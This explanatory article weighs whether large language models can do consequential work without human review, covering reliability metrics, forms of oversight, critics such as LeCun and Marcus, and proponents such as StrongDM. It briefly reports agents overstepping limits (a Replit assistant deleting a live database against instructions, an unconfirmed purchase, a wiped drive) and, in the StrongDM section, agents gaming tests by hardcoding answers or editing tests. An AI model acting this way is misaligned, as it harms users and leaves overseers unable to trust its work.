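# Can large language models be relied on without human oversight?

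## Reliability, errors and the forms of human oversight

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained to predict text, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. They answer questions, summarise records, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks such as processing a refund. People disagree about whether LLMs can do this kind of work without anyone checking it when the result matters. Those who say no argue either that errors are built into how LLMs work or that nobody has yet shown LLMs to be dependable enough. Those who say yes point to rapidly falling error rates, software that can do the checking, and evidence that human review often adds little.

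### How a model produces text, and why its answers vary

An LLM writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the software adds it to the prompt, and the process repeats. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that this loop can amplify errors, since each word the network produces becomes part of its next input. Nothing in the loop itself compares the text with the facts. A model connected to a search engine can look things up, but the results come back as more text for the same loop to continue. A false sentence can therefore be as fluent as a true one. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. A common example is a citation to an article that does not exist.

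Because sampling involves chance, the same request can yield different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, yet the answers still vary. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attribute this to the way servers group requests, in a post quoted by Willison (2025). Servers process requests from many users in batches, whose size changes with traffic. Batch size can affect the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a very slightly different total. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

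### From answers to actions

An agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line, that takes actions over many steps. With these tools, an LLM can take wrong actions as well as make false statements. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle customer-service requests by changing records in a database. In its airline tasks, the number of free bags depends on the passenger's membership level and cabin class. The booking software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it does not check how many bags the customer should pay for, a number the agent enters. If the agent gets the allowance wrong, it makes a booking at the wrong price, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake would give the customer false information, which the customer might question.

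Errors of this kind have already occurred outside tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### Who checks, and when

Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can check, correct or stop what a model does. Some bodies define it more narrowly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) requires at least one person to actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. Graded scales of human control are much older than LLMs, going back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment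 (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). This section distinguishes four forms of oversight, from the closest to the loosest.

The closest form of human oversight is approval of each output, often called having a human in the loop. For example, a programmer may read every command that an agent proposes before letting it run. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, describes approval of every consequential action as the default for most people. It identifies the typical weakness as approval fatigue, in which all requests start to look the same after enough of them. The volume of outputs is also a problem. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

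Supervision by exception, often called human on the loop, is looser. A person watches the process and steps in when something unusual happens. (The Commission uses "human on the loop" more broadly, to include intervention during the system's design.) In practice, the agent often works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval. People seem to move towards this form as they gain experience. Anthropic, an AI company, found that experienced users of its coding agent Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

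In an audit, a reviewer examines a sample of finished work. Any errors have already taken effect, so audits suit work that people can undo or in which a few mistakes do little damage. They can also reveal a pattern of mistakes, which the operator can then fix. The EDPS counts audits as a way of involving human judgment but considers real-time oversight the most consequential, because a person can still stop an output before it affects anybody.

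The last possibility is no oversight at all, where errors are discovered only if someone complains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe agents with almost no oversight, whose users can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change what the agents do. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as when the material is so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors.

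Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability. Autonomy is the extent to which developers designed the agent to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent that must ask before each step has little autonomy, and a weak agent can run unattended on simple tasks. A model's test scores therefore do not determine how much oversight it gets. Somebody has to decide, and a checklist from the EDPS (2026) recommends matching oversight to the level of risk.

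### Advice and unreviewed output

The form of oversight determines whether a model gives advice or makes decisions. A programmer can discard a change that a coding assistant suggests, but when an AI customer-service agent issues a refund, its output is the final action. An error rate that is acceptable in an adviser can be unacceptable in a decision-maker, which is why Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy.

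In practice, a person can approve a system's output without reviewing it. If an official must sign off on every recommendation but accepts each one simply because the system produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as equivalent to an automated one. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. The tool (which was not an LLM) only advised, and officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the recommendation.

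### Why accuracy is not reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right on average. Reliability covers how consistently, robustly and predictably the system behaves, and how bounded the harm is when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues take these four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A consistent agent gives the same result when a request is repeated. A robust agent handles "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" equally well. Predictability means that users can tell in advance when the agent is likely to fail. The last dimension distinguishes minor failures, such as a badly sorted list, from serious ones, such as a deleted file.

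Two measures help show why average accuracy leaves so much out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work such as programming against automatic tests, where a developer can generate five programs and keep one that passes. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. It suits customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the right result.

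Two agents can each score 90% but differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic agent | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

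An organisation that uses the steady agent can find out which tasks the agent fails and give those to a person. It cannot do this with the erratic agent, which might fail at any task. However, the erratic agent is much better if a reliable test that is easy to run can identify a successful attempt.

These agents are the two extremes. If p is an agent's chance of success on a particular task, pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the mathematics behind the lower limit, which is the overall accuracy raised to the power k. The upper limit is the accuracy itself, because p^k is never larger than p. Any agent with 90% accuracy must therefore have a pass^5 between 59% and 90%.

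Real agents fall in between. In 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. That model is long out of date, but its scores illustrate how to read the measure. With the same accuracy, an entirely erratic agent would have had a pass^8 of about 2%, and an entirely steady one 61%. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only some of the time.

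To measure pass^k, testers run each task n times and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, half of the possible groups of five leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 for that task is 50%. Estimates from only a few runs can be misleading. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an unbroken series of successes does not establish a true success rate of 100%. The erratic agent, for example, would get through five runs of a task without a failure 59% of the time. A more basic problem is that researchers often report only the average success rate, and too often from a single run per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Readers cannot tell the steady agent from the erratic one by such a score.

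### Calibration and discrimination

A model can also give a confidence level with each answer, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, testers pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, where 50% is no better than chance.

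Suppose the erratic agent handles 1,000 tasks, reports 90% confidence on each, and succeeds on 900. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A reviewer has to read all 1,000 results to find the 100 failures. Suppose another agent also fails 100 of 1,000 tasks, but reports 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident about its failures, but a reviewer can find all of them by reading only the 100 results with confidence below 97%.

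Supervision by exception therefore depends heavily on discrimination, because something has to pick out the exceptions. It also depends on abstention, where the model declines to answer or passes the case to a person because it is unsure. The EDPS warns against assuming that abstention is automatic. A system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a mechanism for handing the case over.

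### Today and always

The dispute often conflates whether models need oversight today with whether they always will. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM makes claims about both. It cites early experiments that reduced the hallucination rate to about 15% at best, which it calls too high for critical applications. That claim is about particular models, and better ones can overturn it. The piece also argues that hallucinations are inevitable because of how LLMs are built. A falling error rate does not refute this second claim as long as some errors remain.

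But inevitable errors do not by themselves mean that a person must always check. Human work and human review contain errors too, and a model's error rate could fall low enough, without reaching zero, that checking every output is no longer worthwhile. A model may do well enough to work alone on one kind of task today but be far from ready for another. One can consistently believe that most consequential work needs review now and that much of it will not in a few years.

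The two sides part on these questions:

- Can developers eliminate false answers, and how common are such answers now?
- Do small errors add up over a long task until failure becomes likely?
- Do models become more reliable as they become more capable?
- Can software check a model's work in place of a person?
- Do human reviewers catch the errors that models make?
- What has happened where organisations let models work with little review?
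- How low does an error rate have to be for a given kind of work, and who decides?

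## The case for requiring human oversight

Some critics think that errors are built into LLMs, and others think that nobody has yet shown LLMs to be dependable. Both groups recommend human review today, but they disagree about whether a better LLM could remove the need for it.

### LeCun on drifting text and blind actions

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI, a company that is developing an alternative to LLMs and has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. This gives him a commercial stake in the question, although he held these views long before leaving Meta.

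His best-known argument concerns the loop in which an LLM adds one token at a time to its own output. He set it out in a thread on Twitter, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces:

1. Every new token has some probability of taking the text outside the set of correct answers.
2. Errors accumulate, so the probability that an answer is correct falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.
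3. Training can lower the probability of an error at each token but cannot bring it to zero.
4. The only real solution is a model that is equally fluent but does not generate text in this way.

In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The second step assumes that errors at different tokens are independent and that later text never corrects an earlier error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether either assumption holds for a trained model that works with a verifier (an external procedure that checks the model's output). If models correct their own errors often enough, long answers can still be correct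 and the argument fails.

LeCun's other argument applies even to short tasks. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In his view, they lack a world model, a system that predicts what state would follow from the current state of the world and a possible action. Before crossing a road, people use something similar to imagine whether a car will come.

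LeCun expanded on this in a 2026 podcast, which French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* introduces and 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* summarises in Chinese. In one example, a user asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many LLMs recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to get there too. LeCun argues that models that write out their reasoning before answering still lack foresight, because they only compare which text sounds more like a good plan, without working out how each action would change the world.

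LeCun also regards the usual safety training as a soft constraint, because it makes dangerous outputs less likely but an unusual input can still trigger one. He concludes that LLMs cannot become reliable or safe. He proposes instead a system that simulates possible sequences of actions, discards any that would break a safety rule, and picks the one that comes closest to the goal. 鉅亨網 reports that he concedes this could also fail if its designers specify the goal badly or its predictions are inaccurate. He expects engineers to be able to find and fix such faults. Until they did, people would presumably have to check this system too.

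LeCun doubts that a model could learn to predict the world from text, because text contains too little information. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that an LLM's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes a second, has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much. These estimates are rough. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reports another interview in which LeCun assumed 2 megabytes a second and a larger body of text, and both totals came to about 100 terabytes. On those figures the child has seen no more data than the model, so his argument has to rest on what text leaves out. An LLM agent that could foresee the effects of unfamiliar actions as well as a person does would be strong evidence against his argument.

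LeCun's remedy for today's agents is better containment. He told Fortune that rogue AI agents were the result of leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach, so it restricts the damage an agent can do even if nobody reads each command.

### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes LLMs as extremely good approximations of how people use language, but adds that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

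Suppose a network learns to double numbers from examples between 1 and 100. It might fit every example and still give the wrong answer for 5,000, whereas a system that had learned the rule would get every number right. Researchers call this change from familiar to unfamiliar cases distribution shift, and Marcus says he pointed out examples of the problem in 1998.

Good test results may be weak evidence that a model can work alone. Tests often resemble the training data, but real work includes cases that do not. The person who deploys the model usually cannot tell which cases these are, because few people outside the developer know what the training data contains.

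Marcus also says that LLMs lack a stable model of the world, and he connects this with the difficulty of controlling them by instruction. Users tell LLMs not to hallucinate "and they hallucinate anyway", he said at an event in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He is not pessimistic about AI in general. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, could deliver what LLMs probably never will.

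In an older reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten questions whether people have world models in this sense either. He thinks people have messy patterns of thought that come close to a tidy model when they work well. He asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had asked an early GPT model. If a child also gets such questions wrong, ridiculous mistakes do not prove that a system lacks some special faculty that more training could never supply. The reply does not show that more training will be enough.

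Proving Marcus wrong would require a model that reliably solves kinds of problems its developers could not have covered in training. In 2025, he thought the evidence supported his view. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes a study in which Apple researchers tested models that reason at length before answering. The models could not reliably solve classic problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. However, developers have since released much stronger models, and a 2025 model's failure cannot establish a permanent limit.

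### Kambhampati on plans without guarantees

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes a narrower claim about planning. In a workable plan, each step leaves things in a state that allows the next one. Painting a ceiling and painting a ladder are each easy, for example, but someone who paints the ladder first can't stand on it to paint the ceiling until it dries. Researchers say that the subgoals of such a task interact.

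Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argues that LLMs can suggest plausible plans but can neither plan by themselves nor verify a plan. He adds that "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) sets out his reasons. He compares LLMs to a very advanced form of older programs that predicted each word from the few before it, which makes them quick at association but poor at deliberate reasoning. He also looked at research that claimed success in planning, and found that in some cases the subgoals hardly interacted, while in others a person dealt with the interactions by prompting the model until it produced an acceptable plan.

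A team may credit a model with a success rate that depends on a human reviewer rejecting the bad attempts and would drop if the reviewer were removed.

Kambhampati's solution, LLM-Modulo, combines an LLM with separate programs that check each proposed plan against a formal description of the task. He requires these verifiers to be sound, meaning they never approve a plan that breaks the rules in the description. The verifier, rather than the LLM, then guarantees that a plan is correct, but only to the extent that the description is accurate. With a sound verifier, nobody has to read every plan, so his argument supports human review mainly for tasks that nobody can describe formally, such as deciding how to respond to an upset customer.

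He also doubts that a model's written reasoning is good evidence about its answer. According to Communications of the ACM, one of his papers found that the reasoning can appear correct while the final answer is wrong. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning could approve a bad plan.

His claims would take different evidence to refute. If an LLM solved problems with strongly interacting subgoals, without a verifier or a person to reject its failures, that would show that LLMs can plan, but not that they can guarantee a plan, because even a very high success rate is not a guarantee.

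### How the predictions have fared

Some of these critics' claims now look wrong. In the 2024 interview, LeCun said that LLMs could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. In an exchange with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the researcher Adam Brown points out that models have since solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Brown sees no sign that progress is levelling off.

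Agents also complete a good deal of practical work. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a sceptical 2026 essay, reports that the best agents completed between 44% and 49% of the 284 tasks in SWE Atlas, which involve answering questions about software, writing tests and reorganising code. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot plan at all, but the completion rates are far too low for unattended work.

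Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" has held up badly if read as a forecast about capability. Arachne Mag cites an index by Epoch AI, a research institute, that combines results from many tests and shows a smooth rise that has recently sped up. But Arachne Mag also argues that the index measures the best a model can do, which is a poor guide to how it typically behaves.

LeCun now says that LLMs "are becoming really good at generating code", though he still denies that this leads to human-level intelligence. In the system he describes in the 2026 podcast, other components predict physical consequences and enforce safety rules, while LLMs directly complete tasks in areas where reasoning takes place in language, such as code, mathematics and paperwork. Much of the work organisations want to automate falls into these areas. But he also mentions a coding agent that wiped a hard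 drive, and he considers programming the safest use of LLMs partly because people can check code afterwards.

At a conference in 2026, LeCun pointed out that there are still no domestic robots and no level-five cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*). His statement that scaling up LLMs to reach superintelligence is "just never going to work" (The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, 2025) is still untested. He has also predicted that by early 2027 everyone will see the need for a different approach, but because that is a forecast about opinion, its outcome would not show whether LLMs had reached a limit.

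### Reliability that nobody has shown

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a gap between AI's capability and its reliability will slow its use wherever errors have serious consequences. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Their argument does not rely on claims about built-in limits, and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing.

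Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the gap with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It needed only a few hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars drive many more miles until they had shown that the previous version was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor place agents that book travel or serve customers somewhere in between. These agents' mistakes are much less serious than a crash, but still too harmful for them to learn freely by trial and error.

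Their evidence also includes about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. The authors attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to predict how complex models will behave in new conditions.

A tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect a case before the doctor does. The tool was not an LLM, but an LLM's test results can mislead in the same way if the tests contain clues that are missing in practice.

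Other engineers deal with this problem by establishing a safe operating range. Chip makers, for example, test error rates at rising clock speeds and warn customers not to exceed a certain speed. According to the opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, researchers have not managed to define such a range for LLMs. An organisation therefore cannot simply limit a model to requests it is known to handle safely.

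The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, warns that because AI agents act on their own, people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. It adds that current techniques reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes uses.

Organisations seem to limit how much agents do without human intervention. Arachne Mag cites research from February 2026 in which 68% of agents in real use carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption, but it does not prove that the agents would have failed if left alone, since managers may simply have been cautious.

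*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, agrees that there is a gap between capability and reliability and that adoption is slow where safety is at stake. But it objects that they use these points to play down AI's impact. That dispute is mostly about how much AI will change society, and it does not weaken their case for oversight.

Narayanan and Kapoor call requiring a person to approve everything an extreme form of oversight. In most settings it removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves things without checking them or a competitor with a less safe system wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways.

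### Risk that rises with autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their case on what a system is free to do. The authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they sort systems into five levels:

| Type of system | What the model determines | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | A person |
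| Router | Which path the program takes | A person decides how functions work, the system when they run |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | A person decides what the system does, the system how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | A person decides which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

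At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create unforeseen security breaches. Individually harmless actions can also combine into something dangerous. And if a system is usually right, people are more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, news reports and commercial products, and considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that many risks increase with autonomy, as do some benefits, including efficiency and help for users, but they saw no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Their analysis can explain why more freedom gives an agent more ways to fail. However, they did not measure how often agents at each level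 of autonomy cause harm, so it can't establish whether a very accurate agent with great freedom is more dangerous than an inaccurate one with little freedom.

One argument for human oversight draws on a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example is persuasive for irreversible decisions, but much less relevant to an agent that sorts invoices.

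Supporters of full autonomy argue that strong AI could compensate for human error and irrationality, or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI. Better accuracy alone would therefore not change their view; that would require evidence of a large benefit that is only available without human control.

A more practical difficulty is that their text and table define a fully autonomous agent differently. In the text, such an agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". The table leaves out that condition, so it would also cover an ordinary coding agent that writes a program and runs it in a sandbox while a programmer watches. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but it excludes many of the agents that companies want to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of controls offers a way to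 handle those agents, keeping people in charge through access limits and shut-offs without requiring them to approve each step.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think reliability would stop being a problem in unsupervised, high-stakes work if accuracy reached "three to five nines" (99.9% to 99.999%), or between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. At that level, they think it would no longer matter much whether users could predict the failures. They doubt that LLM agents are on course to get there, but they present this as a judgment that could prove wrong.

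The main uncertainty is how quickly reliability will improve. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They therefore do not believe a straight-line projection, under which reliability would reach 100% in about three years. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the work on self-driving software at Tesla, has also said that each tenfold cut is about equally hard. If each cut took two years, an agent that is 90% accurate now would reach 99.9% after two cuts, in four years, and 99.999% after four cuts, in eight years. It would never reach 100%, but it would eventually pass any lower target. The assumption therefore implies a delay of unknown length, which faster research would shorten.

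Arachne Mag predicts that LLMs will remain unreliable well into the future, though not necessarily forever. Since 2022, the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown roughly tenfold a year. Test scores have tended to rise by a similar amount each time computing power multiplies by the same factor. Shortages of money and electricity may soon slow the growth in computing power, which would also slow the rise in scores. The essay acknowledges that there is even less evidence about how computing power affects reliability, and that nobody can make this forecast with much confidence.

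The difference between "not yet" and "never" affects how an organisation should use LLMs. If it accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view, it should keep testing new models on its own work and relax its review once they pass a threshold set in advance. If it accepts Kambhampati's, it should invest in verifiers so that people need to check only what the verifiers cannot, since better test scores are not enough. If it accepts LeCun's, it should plan to replace the LLM wherever a wrong action could do serious harm.

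## The case for relying on models now

People who would let models do consequential work with little or no review make four arguments: models are improving quickly, the people who do the work now also make mistakes, software can check most outputs, and human review takes time and can introduce errors. Few people make all four. For example, a software team that ships code nobody has read relies mainly on automatic checks, while physicians who want AI to handle some patients alone point to doctors' own mistakes. Several supporters sell AI or invest in it.

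### Rapid improvement

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark base their argument on models' progress, using the company's own records. They report that the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If this continues, they think that in 2027 models could do work that takes a person weeks.

Anthropic also measures how often its coding agent finishes a session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours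 instead of the usual two to three days.

An organisation that bases its review rules on last year's error rates may therefore soon be paying people to check outputs that are nearly always right. But this argument supports relying on models next year more than it supports relying on them today. At a 76% success rate, roughly one session in four still failed or needed correction. A Claude model, rather than a person, also judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic sells Claude.

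Justin McCarthy, chief technology officer of the software company StrongDM, thinks models have already passed a turning point. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls that agents working repeatedly on the same program used to accumulate errors until the program collapsed. With a version of Claude released in October 2024, he says, long sessions began to "compound correctness rather than error". If he is right, LeCun's argument about accumulating errors does not hold for this kind of work.

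METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, has also found that progress is speeding up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to AI research. These main conclusions appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They concern what models can do, and Rabanser and colleagues would object that reliability may not improve at the same speed.

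### Fallible people as the benchmark

A model that makes mistakes may still be the better choice if a person would make more of them. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA, the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI alone to become better than either a doctor or a doctor using AI. Their claim excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures.

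Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of their evidence:

- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians, who reviewed 302 of the cases, managed 15.9%.
- A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, at a 19.1% lower cost per case.
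- In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56 days.

Some of the comparisons are unfair to the doctors. Those in the Microsoft study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which no hospital would require. Emanuel and his co-authors also acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations. Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, wants AI to handle some cases alone but said that their claim "remains unproven" (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

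Comparing models with doctors also requires knowing how often doctors are wrong. Emanuel told Southwick that doctors misdiagnose patients at a high rate, but that nobody knows the exact figure, which is partly why he wants more studies in real clinics. He also expects the public to forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine, so people might not accept a model even if it made fewer fatal errors than doctors.

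Two of the co-authors have large financial interests at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and his son Neal runs Curai. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has its own interest in the outcome, insists that physicians must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that patients with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He also argues that performing a diagnostic test is only part of practising medicine.

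A study discussed in Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* found a smaller gap. Reviewers rated 86% of an AI system's decisions as optimal or reasonable, compared with 79% of physicians'. The AI and the physicians disagreed in 199 cases, and in 111 of these at least one of the two recommendations was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician made the worse recommendation in 71 of those 111 cases and the AI in 40. The AI did better overall, but following it every time would have meant accepting the worse recommendation in those 40 cases. The researchers concluded that such a tool could help doctors make decisions, which is a more modest claim than Emanuel's.

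Anthropic staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed several models the work up to that point and asked for the next step, and a separate Claude model compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Suggestions from the best model from November 2025 were rated better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from an April 2026 model 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. A model can therefore be a useful second opinion when a person is struggling, but a poor replacement for that person when they are working well.

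### Checks that replace reading

StrongDM has gone further than most companies in removing review. In July 2025, McCarthy and two colleagues started a team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. They call the result a software factory. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) connects it with the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where no person looks at the code. Willison finds the ban on review the most interesting rule, because LLMs are known for mistakes that no human would make.

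McCarthy's team made little progress until it added automatic tests, and then the agents started to cheat. A test might ask whether a function returns "true" for a certain input, for example, and an agent can pass by writing a function that always returns "true". An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to suit its code. The team responded in three steps:

1. It wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. They work like exam questions that students have not seen in advance.
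2. It replaced pass or fail with a measure called satisfaction, the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. An LLM helps to judge this.
3. It built working copies of outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

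People still design the specifications, choose the scenarios and watch the scores, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*. The method therefore moves human judgment from the code to the description of what the code should do. If nobody thinks of a scenario, it goes untested. StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, so a gap in the tests could let in an intruder.

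McCarthy shows that a team can work this way, but he doesn't report how many faults reached customers or how that compares with human-reviewed code. The factory is also expensive. He thinks a team that spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on running models has room for improvement. StrongDM has a commercial reason to praise the method because it sells software and recommends its own tools to other teams.

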